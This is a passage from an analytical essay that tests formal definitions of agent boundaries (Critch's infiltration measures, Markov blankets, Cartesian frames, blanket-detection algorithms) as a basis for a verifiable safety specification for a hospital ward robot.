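Bits don't measure harm either. One bit could determine whether a patient's heart keeps beating, while the random vibration of the bed may send many bits into her tissue with no noticeable effect. A hospital that wanted to limit injuries would have to give some variables in V more weight than others, so it would again have to decide what counts as harm.

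### Average or maximum

Critch mentions the average, a discounted average and the maximum as ways to combine the steps, but doesn't choose one. Suppose the environment overwrites the viscera with a fresh coin toss at one of 1,000 steps, and the boundary is perfect at all the others. The average infiltration is 0.001 bits and the maximum is 1 bit. If this happened once in the 288,000 steps of a night shift on the ward, the average would be about 0.0000035 bits. A hospital that limited only the average could therefore approve a robot that breaches a patient's boundary once a night.

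A discounted average gives less weight to later steps. If the weight falls by one percent per step, a breach at the first step contributes 0.01 bits and the same breach 500 steps later contributes about 0.00007. Discounting therefore understates late injuries, since a broken wrist is as bad for a patient at the end of the shift as at the start, though it may suit an investor valuing returns.

The maximum is less safe than it looks, because it doesn't distinguish one breach from 1,000. Both give a maximum of 1 bit. It can also understate the risk when the timing of a breach is uncertain, because mutual information is an average over all the histories possible under φ, and Agg takes the maximum only over time steps. Suppose that instead of one breach at a known step, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a breach at every step. Infiltration is then about 0.0005 bits at each step, so the maximum falls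 from 1 bit to about 0.0005 bits, even though the chance of at least one breach in 1,000 steps is 63 percent.

Hospitals rarely know in advance when an accident will happen, so the maximum would be small for most of the accidents they worry about. Infiltration is also a property of the whole distribution, while Dalrymple's features score single trajectories, so someone would have to define a version for individual trajectories to use it in his scheme.

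### The length of a time step

In Critch's formulas, the resolution of the time steps can determine whether the leak is large or zero. He suggests that future work could add a parameter for this resolution, but he doesn't think it is crucial.

Suppose a needle moves toward a patient at ten centimetres a second while she is looking away. Her skin is about two millimetres thick. With ten steps a second, as in the ward's world model, the needle moves a centimetre per step. It can be outside her skin at one step and inside her body at the next. An observer could not have predicted this from her boundary, so the needle adds to infiltration. With 1,000 steps a second, the needle moves a tenth of a millimetre per step and spends about twenty steps in the skin. It no longer goes directly from E to V, and an observer who knows the complete state of her skin can predict that it will reach the tissue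 underneath.

The formulas can also fail to detect the needle as an influence of the environment on the active boundary. Suppose the modeller treats the outer layer of the skin as P and the inner layer as A. If the time steps are short enough, the environment reaches only the outer layer in one step and the viscera reach only the inner one, so all four forbidden influences are absent whatever the needle does. Since nothing travels faster than light, steps of about three picoseconds are short enough for layers a millimetre thick. The same construction gives a perfect boundary to a rock or a cubic metre of air. Critch's informal requirement that the viscera mostly control A might exclude some of these cases, but the two formulas do not.

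Zarncke (2025) remarks in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* that the only true physical blanket is the light cone, the region a signal can reach without exceeding the speed of light. All other boundaries leak, and they have to, because an agent with no leaks couldn't learn or cooperate. Zarncke therefore accepts a boundary if no more than a small amount ε of mutual information crosses it. But when he set ε as low as was practical in a simulation, his program grouped agents that shared resources or otherwise interacted as a single agent. Critch doesn't propose a value for such a threshold, and anyone choosing one would also have to choose a time step.

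### Observing and intervening

Both formulas depend on φ, the distribution over histories. One researcher had planned to approximate Critch's measures with deep learning, but gave up because of this dependence. He considered Lenia, a computer simulation in which simple local rules produce patterns that hold their shape as they move. Suppose φ covers only worlds that contain one such pattern, a glider, moving through empty space. So little happens there that many arbitrary ways of dividing the world into inside and outside have low infiltration. If φ also covers worlds in which the glider meets bullets and other patterns, most of these divisions no longer have low infiltration. But then someone has to decide which encounters to include and how likely they are.

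He accepted that the physical world might have one correct distribution that all observers could eventually agree on. Without such a distribution, he thought one should start from stable mechanisms in the world, such as a gun that fires in random directions, and find boundaries by intervening on them. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves the rest of the mechanism alone.

A small change to the worked example illustrates the problem. Suppose the environment still overwrites the viscera at every step (q = 1), but uses a coin that comes up 1 with probability p instead of a fair coin. Infiltration is then H(p), which falls from 1 bit for a fair coin to 0.47 bits at p = 0.9, 0.08 bits at p = 0.99 and zero at p = 1. At p = 1, the environment has total control over the viscera, but observing E_t provides no information because it is always 1. An experimenter who set E_t to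 0 would discover this control because V_{t+1} would also become 0.

On the ward, the world model and the robot's policy together supply φ. This answers part of the objection, because the hospital doesn't have to choose φ separately. But suppose the policy is to crush the patient's wrist with the same force at midnight every night. Anyone who knows the policy can already predict this, so observing the robot adds no information about the wrist. Infiltration falls as the injury becomes more predictable, so a limit on infiltration could accept this robot but would reject one that sometimes crushes the wrist at random.

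Part (d) of the definition might help, since it compares the living system with a decision rule that ignores the environment, and Critch wants the comparison to be exact for every state of the environment. But both of his example error measures are averages, so they could miss the same cases.

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, distinguish actual from potential influence. Mutual information measures actual influence, which is how much the observed changes in a cause alter its effect. Channel capacity measures potential influence, which is the most information the cause could transmit if someone chose its values for that purpose. When the environment always overwrites the viscera, the capacity is one bit, even if the environment never changes. At q = 0.5, the capacity is 0.322 bits, just above the 0.311 bits transmitted when a fair coin sets the environment's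 value.

Janzing and colleagues prefer mutual information to capacity because capacity depends on how the effect responds to rare inputs, which is hard to estimate from limited data. For safety, though, rare inputs are often the ones that matter. Capacity also measures how vulnerable a patient is rather than whether anyone has hurt her. The capacity from any room to any patient is high, because the room could always contain something that would kill her. Judging a robot requires a narrower comparison between what happens to the patient under the robot's policy and what would have happened under another policy. Someone has to choose that other policy, much as the definition of harm required a default outcome.

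Conditional mutual information can also miss an influence that does vary. Janzing and colleagues prove that it never exceeds their measure of causal strength and can fall far below it when the causes depend on each other. Suppose the environment tosses a fair coin once and keeps the result. The patient's eyes register it, so from then on P_t = E_t. If the environment overwrites her viscera with E_t at every step, infiltration is zero, because the observer already knows E_t from P_t. Likewise, a needle would add nothing to infiltration if she could see it coming and predict its path perfectly.

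Their remedy is to imagine cutting the causal arrow from E to V like a wire and feeding the loose end random values with the same overall frequencies as E. The strength of the arrow is the distance between the original distribution and the resulting one. In the example, the cut end receives a fresh fair coin flip and the viscera no longer match the eyes, which gives a strength of one bit. This method misses E's control over V if E is always 1, because the loose end then also receives a 1 and nothing changes. Detecting that control requires deliberately setting E to a value it never normally takes.

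Experiments can also separate systems that look like one when only observed. Zarncke's program classified several solar panels as one agent because they all responded to sunlight in the same way. Covering one panel would have shown that the others kept working. He notes that interventions would reveal the causal structure but leaves them for later work. DeepMind (2022) described a method that uses interventions and treats agents as systems that adapt their behaviour when there is a change in how their actions influence the world.

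Nobody can carry out most of these experiments on patients. Interventions are easy to run in a world model, but the results depend on how the model responds to situations its builders may never have observed. The modeller also has to choose which interventions to try. Replacing the air in the ward with random noise, for example, would destroy everyone's boundary without revealing much about the robot.

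### Cartesian frames and active inference

Critch compares his definition with two earlier ways of separating an agent from its environment. One is Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a frame as a set of acts, a set of environment states, and a function that assigns an outcome to every pair of them. One of their examples is a driver who chooses between a seaside road and the highway. The numbers represent how much she likes each outcome:

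| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The driver can choose either row in any weather. In a Cartesian frame, this freedom is an assumption, so the agent and the environment are separate by construction and there is no leakage to measure. Critch describes his own formalism as much like a Cartesian frame extended through time. He also divides what Garrabrant calls the agent into a boundary and viscera.

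Unlike infiltration, frames capture a loss of options. If someone closes the highway, the driver loses a row of the table, although nothing has crossed her skin. Garrabrant and colleagues can treat the driver with fewer options as a subagent of the driver she was before, so a specification in terms of frames could forbid the robot to remove a patient's options. Frames are also more general. Garrabrant notes in *Boundaries vs Frames* that one can recast every boundary as a frame, but not the reverse.

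He also disagrees with Critch on more than terminology. He thinks it is a mistake to build the theory on physical nodes, and would rather treat the viscera, boundary and environment as features of the world. But he acknowledged that his own more recent formalism, finite factored sets, couldn't yet represent the direction in which information flows, and said Critch's post made him see how important that direction was.

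Critch's picture is even closer to active inference, a theory of living systems by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. A 2022 textbook by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston has a diagram that Critch calls nearly identical to his own, with sensing and acting as the two parts of a Markov blanket. Critch discovered the book only after finishing his second draft. He had built his definition from Judea Pearl's work on causation because he found Friston's own writings hard to follow on what counts as a decision or an action.

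In active inference, a living system acts to minimize free energy, an upper limit on how surprising its observations are according to its own model of the world. Less probable observations are more surprising, and one with probability 1/8 has a surprise of three bits. Goals take the form of strong expectations. In a comment on *Understanding agency through Markov blankets*, a reader gives the example "I will be well fed", which a person expects and makes come true by eating.

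Critch thinks it is a crucial mistake to treat living systems as minimizing free energy, for three reasons. Many organisms settle for good enough instead of optimizing. Organisms can also bargain with each other to save energy and spend it on other goals, which the theory overlooks. And he thinks a tendency to keep themselves working as decision-makers is a likelier explanation for why organisms exist than a tendency to avoid surprise. The second reason is the least convincing, because free energy in Friston's sense is a statistical quantity, and an animal that saves calories doesn't necessarily reduce it.

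The disagreement affects what a safety specification would protect. If avoiding surprise were all that was good for a patient, a robot might serve her best by keeping her days as uniform as possible. Defenders of active inference would answer that she expects to walk and see her friends, so confinement would surprise her. The robot would then need to know her expectations, whereas Critch's formulas require only the flow of information across her boundary.

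Some work in Friston's tradition also treats separation as a matter of degree. Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, assigns each point in space a number between 0 and 1 that measures how close the inside and outside are to being independent, given a local blanket. These numbers could show where a boundary is weak, whereas Critch's measures give one total for the whole boundary.

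But a clear boundary isn't enough to make something a living system. Another commenter on *Understanding agency through Markov blankets* pointed out that a rock has one too, and that it usually lasts much longer than an animal's. Someone replied that a hammer blow would destroy the rock's boundary but only injure a person. A hammer blow is an intervention, so this reply relies on more than the two formulas.

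## Finding the boundaries in a model of the physical world

Critch's definition starts from a division of the world into viscera, boundary and environment. To use it on the ward, someone has to find that division for each patient, because a model of matter in space and time doesn't include labels for the patients.

Suppose the model divides a ward of 240 cubic metres into one-centimetre cubes and records the density, temperature and motion of the matter in each. That makes 240 million cubes, of which an average patient fills about 70,000. At ten steps a second, a night shift produces about 69 trillion of these records. An engineer can't define the patient as a fixed region of space, because the patient turns over in bed and walks to the bathroom. A fixed list of atoms doesn't work either, because the patient breathes, drinks and sheds skin.

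### The grasshopper

*Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (Demski, 2023) presents an argument by Sam Eisenstat that Markov blankets can't be used to find an agent automatically. The model is a graph in which each node is a variable and each arrow is a direct influence. A Markov blanket is a set of nodes that stays the same whatever values the variables take, but an agent can end up in different places depending on what happens to it.

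In Lakin's summary of a conversation with Demski, the agent is a grasshopper that may hop in either of two directions. For example, it might sit in cell 10 of a row of numbered cells, each about the size of the grasshopper. It hops to cell 13 if a shadow falls from the left and to cell 7 if one falls from the right. Each node of the graph describes one cell at one second.

At the start, the modeller can draw a blanket around cell 10. One second later, the grasshopper is in either cell 7 or cell 13. If the inside of the blanket includes both cells, it contains a cell of empty air. If it includes only one, the grasshopper is outside whenever it hops the other way, and if it includes neither, the grasshopper is always outside. More hops make this worse. After ten hops of three cells each, the grasshopper may be in any of 11 cells, so a region certain to contain it also contains ten cells of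 air.

A hospital would face the same choice. If it protected every place where a patient might be, the robot could hardly enter the ward. If it protected only the places where she is certain to be, she would lose her protection when she got out of bed.

Observing where the grasshopper lands doesn't help, because a Markov blanket is a property of the probability model before any values are known. Demski notes that if an observer knew every value, all variables would be trivially independent and any set of nodes would be a blanket. The only way he saw to keep using Markov blankets was to draw the graph so that one node represents the agent at each moment, wherever it is, but drawing that graph requires having already found the agent.

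### A blanket that can move

The alignment researcher John Wentworth commented on Demski's post that this notion of a blanket was too narrow. Demski had described a cut through the graph, which Wentworth called a structural blanket. More generally, a blanket can be any random variable that makes one group of variables independent of another. One such variable might be the temperature of whichever cell the grasshopper is in. No single node contains this temperature, but the complete state of the meadow determines it.

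Demski accepted the correction, first marking the post as "no longer endorsed" and later replacing that label with a note that his argument had unnecessarily assumed that blankets must relate nicely to a causal model.

Wentworth thought part of the argument still held. If modellers don't know where the agent will be, they presumably don't know which variables form its blanket, so the simplest version of the idea lacks an account of where the agent is. Demski disagreed and argued that one can know that variables such as skin temperature and lighting together form a blanket without knowing where the skin is.

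Demski is right about the definition, but it doesn't help the engineer much, because someone still has to write a function that finds the patient. To calculate her skin temperature from 240 million cubes, the function must first identify which cubes contain her skin. The blanket can move because the function repeats this at every step.

According to Demski, Eisenstat was "somewhat satisfied" by Wentworth's reply but saw a drawback. A structural blanket inherits the graph's arrows, so a modeller can tell which influences go in and which come out. An arbitrary random variable has no arrows to show this, but Critch needs some notion of input and output to separate the passive boundary from the active one.

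A commenter on the post suggested recovering the arrows by building a smaller causal model on top of the physical one. The smaller model has variables such as "skin temperature", and a map assigns each state of the physical model to a state of the smaller one. Interventions on the two models also have to correspond. Cooling the patient's skin by one degree means changing different cubes depending on where she lies, but every way of doing it should have the same effects in the smaller model. If a wet cloth and a draught cool her equally but only the cloth wakes her, the smaller model needs another variable.

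Another commenter pointed out that Critch already defines the boundary as a function of the world's complete state, so it can depend on where the agent is. Demski expected this to be equivalent to Wentworth's proposal. If so, the grasshopper isn't a counterexample to Critch's definition. The example still shows how much the definition depends on the functions that divide up the state.

### Time without a common clock

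Critch's definition also requires a global discrete clock, because it compares the whole world at one step with the whole world at the next. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple calls such a clock "clearly inadequate". He prefers a partial order of causal precedence, which orders two events only if one precedes the other in a chain of causes. If a nurse washes her hands on the third floor while the robot recharges in the basement, and neither event affects the other, the model doesn't have to specify which came first.

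One could then require that every chain of influence from an outside event to an inside event include an event at the boundary. This condition no longer depends on the length of a time step. But a needle and a handshake would both satisfy it, because both act on the patient through her skin. To tell them apart, someone would have to rewrite the infiltration formula for events without time steps. Dalrymple thinks a partial order may be enough for his purposes.

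Garrabrant wants to remove the dependence on physical time. *Apply to the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop for AI Safety* (Lakin, 2023) lists the move from physical to logical time as an open question. Logical time orders events roughly by what depends on what in reasoning, even where this differs from the order on the clock. Suppose the robot's software predicts at nine o'clock that a patient will refuse her pills at ten, so the robot doesn't bring them. The robot's choice comes first by the clock, but it depends on how she would decide, so her decision comes first in logical time. If the software learned to predict her by watching her behaviour, the robot is acting on a decision she hasn't made yet, even though nothing has leaked out of her brain in Critch's sense.

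Garrabrant's approach draws on logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Dalrymple considers the approach clearly better than a partial order and wouldn't be shocked if it turned out to be necessary, but he says that working out how to define boundaries is even harder with it.

### Two models, two boundaries

Even a method that handles movement and time might find a boundary that exists in the model but not in the patient. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2022) criticize Friston's theory of living systems on these grounds in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. In statistics, a Markov blanket is a property of nodes in a network that a scientist draws to describe something. Bruineberg and colleagues call these "Pearl blankets", after Judea Pearl, who introduced the concept, and use "Friston blankets" for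 supposed physical boundaries between organisms and their surroundings. Inferring a Friston blanket from a Pearl blanket requires an extra premise about the world, and they argue that this premise, rather than the mathematics, supports most of the conclusions.

A blanket depends on the model. Suppose room temperature affects a patient's skin temperature, which in turn affects her core temperature, and there are no other influences. If one modeller includes all three variables, skin temperature is the blanket around core temperature. A second modeller has no skin sensors and records only room and core temperature, so room temperature is the blanket in the second model. Neither modeller has made a mistake, and if both know the true probabilities, they make identical predictions of core temperature from room temperature.

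On the ward, this could matter for a patient with an insulin pump. A model for tracking her blood sugar might place the pump inside her boundary, because the pump and her body constantly regulate each other. A model for preventing collisions might represent it as a separate object clipped to her belt. Each can be accurate for its own purpose. If the robot takes the pump away for cleaning, that counts as a boundary violation only under the first model.

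The hospital could protect every boundary found in any adequate model, but each one would restrict the robot further, and eventually it might not be allowed to do anything. It could protect only the boundaries found in all the models, but then the pump would have no protection. If people choose between the models instead, the boundary will depend partly on their judgement. Evan Miyazono has called for a method of confirming that a violation specified in one scientific model corresponds to the same violation in another. The two ward models would fail this test, so the hospital would at least know that it had to make a decision about the pump.

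The objection is less damaging to Dalrymple's proposal than to a claim to have found an organism's one true boundary, because his guarantees hold only relative to a world model. In a published reply to Bruineberg and colleagues, one commentator argued that nobody should expect a general theory of agents to provide a single boundary. But verification requires a single answer to whether the robot may take the pump, even if the theory allows several boundaries.

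### Labels or built-in boundaries

Dalrymple describes two ways of getting bounded entities into a world model. In the one he mainly intends to use, humans help create the model in a language that describes only causes and is neutral about boundaries. Someone then adds a layer of interpretation that identifies the bounded entities. On the ward, a nurse might mark the variables that describe each patient.

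Alternatively, the modelling language could have boundaries built in, so that an AI system writing a model would be more likely to include people and other moral patients. Dalrymple expects this might also help with models that work on several scales at once. Engineers already simulate a flowing liquid by dividing it into cells and tracking the net flow across each cell's boundary.

But the engineer puts the walls of these cells wherever is convenient, and the liquid passes straight through them. A language in which everything has a boundary doesn't show which boundaries matter morally, so people would still have to label the moral patients. Those labels may also go out of date. If a woman gives birth after the labels are assigned, the specification needs a rule that recognizes the baby as a moral patient.

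The Foresight Institute's *Working Group 3* discussed a similar choice between using Markov blankets to identify boundaries from correlations and describing boundaries in a way that lets humans understand and respect them. It suggested applications in software, video games, computer security and biology. Video games would be convenient for testing because the program already stores which objects belong to which character, so researchers could check a detector's output against that record.

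### The workshops of 2024

Researchers met twice in 2024 to work on these questions. The Conceptual Boundaries Workshop took place on 10–12 February. Lakin lists thirteen participants, including Critch, Dalrymple, Garrabrant and Demski. Manuel Baltieri, who co-wrote the critique *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, also came, as did Jeff Beck, who later published a method for detecting blankets. They met to explore what boundaries could be used for and to identify promising research projects. In the call for participants, Lakin had asked, for example, what one would need to specify a formal language for an ethics based on boundaries.

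The Mathematical Boundaries Workshop in April was supposed to turn the idea into a more concrete model. Few people from the earlier workshop attended, and Dalrymple couldn't come. One talk, on the good regulator theorem, was so engaging that the participants spent the rest of the workshop on related ideas. The theorem says roughly that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. But the small group that went through the talk's vocabulary found that they meant different things by the key words. The speaker thought of E and A as sets, while others were translating them into more abstract structures from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how structures relate and combine. According to the Topos Institute account, the group wanted to negotiate the meaning of "boundary" but had to start with "system" and "dynamics". The account recommends that the organizers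 of any later workshop settle such terms in advance.

The account also proposes a vocabulary based on a theory by the mathematician David Jaz Myers. Every system has an interface, which determines how it can connect to other systems. An interaction combines several interfaces into one, and applying it to systems with those interfaces produces a larger system. For example, a robot, a bed and a patient could be three systems that together form a ward, which has its own interface with the corridor. This is a version of the built-in approach, because nothing counts as a system without an interface.

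The proposal still lacked definitions of a state space, time, and a part of a system. The ward model most needs the last of these, because a modeller who describes the whole ward as one system cannot yet use the proposal's vocabulary to specify which part is the patient.

One organizer later distinguished two things that people had been calling boundaries. Some are physical, like a membrane. Others are ranges within which an organism can stay alive, and might be better called margins or "viability regimes". A patient whose temperature rises to 42°C has left such a range, even if the cause is entirely inside her body, and a program that searches for membranes would not report the change.

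### Detecting objects from data

In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) presented an algorithm that labels the parts of a system without human help. They work in Friston's tradition but concede that a Markov blanket shows only one possible way to divide a system. Every microscopic element has a blanket at every moment, and the number of blankets grows combinatorially with the number of components. Beck and Ramstead therefore look for the division that allows the simplest description of the whole system.

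The algorithm takes measurements of many small elements over time, such as the positions of particles. At every step, it labels each element as environment, boundary or interior. It also estimates three groups of large-scale variables: s for the environment, b for the boundary and z for the interior. Each element's measurements depend only on the group that matches its current label. In the version they tested, the next values of the large-scale variables are a linear function of the present ones, plus noise, with two influences set to zero:

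| Present value | Next s | Next b | Next z |
|---|---|---|---|
| s (environment) | allowed | allowed | **zero** |
| b (boundary) | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| z (interior) | **zero** | allowed | allowed |

Labels can change over time, but an element has to become part of the boundary before it can move between the interior and the environment. The algorithm alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the large-scale variables, then adjusts the model's parameters and starts again. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each test and kept the run that scored best on a measure that rewards a good fit and penalizes complexity.

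Such a boundary could follow a grasshopper, since the labels on cells would change as it arrived or left. The independence condition also applies to whole histories instead of single moments, so an observer who knows the boundary's whole history learns nothing more about the interior's history from the environment's history.

Beck and Ramstead tested the algorithm on four simulations:

| Simulation | What the algorithm labelled as an object |
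|---|---|
| Newton's cradle, with five hanging balls that collide | Most often, the moving balls |
| A burning fuse | The flame, with a boundary at its front and back |
| The Lorenz attractor, a point moving chaotically between two loops | The point while it is near the left loop |
| Particle Lenia, in which particles form a cell-like structure | Five objects, including a membrane and a nucleus at different stages |

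The fuse is the most encouraging case. Critics had argued that Markov blankets can't describe a flame because its matter keeps changing. The algorithm learned from 200 simulated flames, each measured at 200 places and 800 points in time, and its labels followed the flame along the fuse. When one flame went out, its object label disappeared. Some other runs labelled the burnt section behind the flame as the object, but they scored lower.

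Newton's cradle is harder to interpret. An older method with a static blanket had found a single object centred on the middle ball, regardless of how the balls moved. The new algorithm commonly found one of two solutions. In one, the moving balls are the object and the boundary consists of balls that briefly gain speed in a collision, so most of the time the boundary contains no balls. In the other, the stationary balls are the boundary, and a moving ball is the object on one side and the environment on the other. Beck and Ramstead point out that both solutions match how people naturally see the toy. Since both boundaries are reasonable for the same five balls, a specification would have to choose one.

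The other two tests suggest that the algorithm's objects aren't always things one could protect. The Lorenz simulation has only one point, so "object" and "environment" are two phases of its motion. In Particle Lenia, the algorithm gave the membrane a new label when it developed rotating, tail-like structures. If a similar program gave a patient a new label when she stood up, a rule protecting the original object might no longer apply to her.

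Beck and Ramstead also use blankets to sort objects into types. Two objects are the same type if their boundaries behave the same way statistically, whatever is inside. A mannequin that perfectly imitated a patient's outward behaviour would be the same type of object as the patient. The algorithm might supply candidates for protection, but people would have to decide which of them are moral patients.

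More immediately, this version can't be relied on for prediction, as Beck and Ramstead acknowledge. It treats any nonlinear behaviour as noise, and without new observations its labels soon drift towards being equally likely. Beck and Ramstead intend to address both problems with nonlinear models. Before the robot moves, a verifier must know where a patient's boundary will probably be, so for now the algorithm is better suited to labelling recordings of past shifts than to checking plans for future ones.

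### Finding agents by experiment

Beck and Ramstead's algorithm uses only observations. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's method, which uses interventions to test whether a system adapts when its actions have different effects, as an agent would. For example, a rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it won't change if someone widens the pipe.

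The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left one. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose only 75 percent of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. If it goes right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it goes left. Suppose the experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and lets the mouse learn this over many trials. If the mouse switches to going left, its decision rule depends on where the cheese usually is.

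A further experiment shows what the mouse wants. The experimenter makes the chance of getting cheese independent of the mouse's position, then changes how slippery the ice is. If the mouse no longer adapts to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. To find such dependencies, the algorithm holds all but two variables fixed, changes one and checks whether the other responds. Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies the decisions, the goals and which agent each belongs to under strong assumptions, such as that the agents always choose the best available option and that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way. Under weaker conditions, the method can still detect decisions but may also report some that don't exist.

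The method could help decide which entities in a finished world model are agents. It doesn't find agents among cubes of matter, because it starts with variables such as the mouse's position, which no one can measure without first identifying the mouse.

The results also depend on what one includes in the system. If a heater starts cooling the room, a thermostat won't adapt, so by itself it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is one. Similarly, a trained AI policy that no longer learns generally isn't an agent, while the training process is.

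For a hospital, the more serious problem is that a person can need protection without counting as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say their method reliably classifies humans as agents because people usually adapt when they learn that their actions have different consequences. A patient in a coma can't adapt, so the test would put her in the same category as the rock, even though she needs the specification's protection more than most patients do.

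## Telling a violation from an accepted crossing

Knowing where a person's boundary lies isn't enough to decide which crossings to forbid. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple gives the example of a person who consents to have a surgeon cut out a cancerous tumour. A system that only protected boundaries would stop the surgeon from cutting the patient's skin, and neither of them could override it.

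The ward robot can avoid this problem by never cutting anyone. A guard that also stops violations by other people can't avoid it that way, because a surgeon's knife cutting the skin looks much like an attacker's. Such a guard would leave cancer patients worse off than they are now, because the tumour lies inside the boundary and the guard would neither remove it nor let anyone else do so.

### Predicting the patient from the inside

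Part (d) of Critch's definition might separate the two knives. It requires the boundary and viscera together to make decisions that keep the living system going. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch describes these decisions with a decision rule, a function

r : V × A × P → Δ(V × A).

The rule uses the present state of a patient's viscera, active boundary and passive boundary to assign probabilities to the next state of her viscera and active boundary. The state of the room, E, is not an input. For example, if she is in pain and can see the call button, the rule might assign a 90 percent probability to her starting to reach for it.

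Description error measures how badly the rule predicts what the patient does, not how wisely she acts, so a rule can describe a heavy smoker perfectly. Critch suggests calculating it with either the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence or the Wasserstein distance. The KL divergence is the average number of extra bits of surprise for an observer who predicts with the rule instead of the true probabilities. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one would have to move the predicted probabilities to match the true ones. If the rule puts the patient's finger a millimetre from where it really is, the Wasserstein distance is small, but the KL divergence is infinite if the rule gave the true position zero probability.

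Under Critch's requirement, the error is zero only if the rule's probabilities are correct for every state of the patient and the room. Zero error therefore implies zero infiltration. The rule makes the same prediction whether the robot is beside the bed or in the corridor. If that prediction is correct in both cases, the robot's position gives an observer who knows V, A and P no further information about what happens to the patient next. The same holds for everything else in the room, so learning E adds no information, and infiltration is zero by definition.

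For the KL version, a standard identity gives the exact relationship at each step:

description error = infiltration + the rule's own inaccuracy.

The last term is the KL divergence between the rule and the best possible prediction from V, A and P alone. It can't be negative, so description error is never less than infiltration. In the earlier four-bit example, the environment overwrites the viscera one time in ten, and infiltration is 0.052 bits. The best rule gives a 95 percent chance that the viscera copy the passive boundary, and its error is also 0.052 bits. A rule that gives a 99 percent chance has an error of about 0.11 bits.

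Critch then adds up the errors over a period. If the total is small, the rule fits well, which means the boundary has stayed fairly intact and the patient's own decisions haven't stopped the rule from describing her. In this sense she has survived. Critch also defines a situation rule, which predicts the environment and passive boundary without using the viscera. It fits well if little leaks out of the patient and her surroundings remain hospitable. Survival requires both rules to keep fitting well.

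This only makes sense if the decision rule stays the same. A corpse is easy to predict, so if the rule were refitted every day, a patient's death would look like an improvement. But a fixed rule can also fail when nobody has done anything wrong. A commenter on Critch's post asked what happens to the boundaries of someone who loses agency over several years before dying. A rule fitted to a woman at sixty may describe her badly at eighty if she has developed dementia.

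### Two paramecia and a surgeon

Critch's example of an accepted crossing involves two paramecia, single-celled organisms named Alex and Bailey. Alex's decision rule leads it to open its boundary to exchange DNA. Critch says the exchange crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it if Alex opens up in a way that lets Bailey's decision rule keep operating, and that rule leads Bailey to open up too.

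Surgery seems to be an accepted crossing because the patient hears the diagnosis, signs the form and lies down on the operating table in accordance with her decision rule. A man who stabs her in the car park violates her boundary because he bypasses that rule.

However, the formulas treat an accepted crossing as an error too. Suppose one of Alex's genes comes in two variants, and Bailey has registered nothing that reveals which one Alex carries. Once the gene is inside Bailey, infiltration is one bit, so any rule for Bailey has an error of at least one bit at that step. The error would be just as large if Alex had forced the gene in. Critch's verdict therefore depends on whether Bailey's rule led it to open, a condition he states in words but not in the mathematics.

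To add this condition, the specification would have to refer to exactly what the patient decided before the anaesthetic. Giving the active boundary an "open" state and ignoring errors while she is in it would not be enough, because a patient who agreed to lose a tumour would then have no protection against losing a kidney in the same operation. The specification would have to use her earlier decision because the rule that describes her when she's awake stops operating under anaesthetic.

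The criteria of acceptance and survival can also conflict, as in Miyazono's question about euthanasia. A patient who asks to die may be following her decision rule, but the rule stops describing her when she dies. Critch's account includes both criteria and doesn't rank them.

Cells pose a similar puzzle. A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* pointed out that viruses generally don't break through a cell's membrane, because the cell lets them in. It lets nutrients in too, so the commenter couldn't see how to distinguish infection from feeding without referring to the cell's preferences. One answer uses Critch's idea of survival: a cell that takes in sugar carries on as before, whereas an infected cell may make copies of the virus until it bursts. But this distinguishes the two only by what happens afterwards, since the cell opens its boundary in both cases.

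Four cases on the ward show how the two tests differ:

| Case | Did her decision rule lead her to accept it? | Does the rule still describe her afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| An operation she wants | Yes | Yes |
| A harmless injection while she sleeps | No | Yes |
| Soup that someone has poisoned | Yes | No |
| A needless operation she agreed to because of a lie | Yes | Yes |

A boundary can be violated even if it survives. After the February 2024 workshop, one participant distinguished actions that violate a boundary from those that dissolve it. He said that injecting someone with harmless saline against their will violates their boundary, while injecting them with a deadly poison dissolves it, and he thought preventing dissolution was more important. Someone replied by asking about a person forced to accept several saline injections every day. Each injection does no lasting damage, but together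 they may leave the person with little control over their own body.

### Poison and the question of dose

Suppose someone puts arsenic in a patient's soup. If the modeller counts the lining of her mouth and gut as part of the passive boundary, the arsenic reaches her blood only through that boundary. An observer who knows the complete state of the lining learns nothing more by looking at the kitchen, so infiltration is zero.

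The decision rule may not detect the poisoning either. It takes P as an input, so a rule that includes the chemistry of arsenic can correctly predict that her organs will fail. The problem is general because, by the identity above, if any function can serve as a decision rule, the best rule's error at each step equals the infiltration. Measuring description error then adds no information beyond the infiltration itself.

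Classifying the poisoning as a violation requires restricting which rules are allowed. A rule that describes only how the patient perceives, thinks and moves while her organs work would no longer fit once those organs fail. Critch leaves the family of rules open and says the choice isn't crucial for his post, but in a safety specification it determines whether poisoning someone counts as a violation.

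Even then, the error shows only that something went wrong. It would also rise if the patient died of a heart attack. Critch's situation rule allows for a hostile environment, but that environment includes the cook, the robot and everyone else. Dalrymple's criterion for piercing a boundary is more useful here because it measures the difference a particular act made. An act pierces the boundary if it widens the gap in accuracy between the simplified model of a person and the best model that has the same variables but lets influences cross anywhere.

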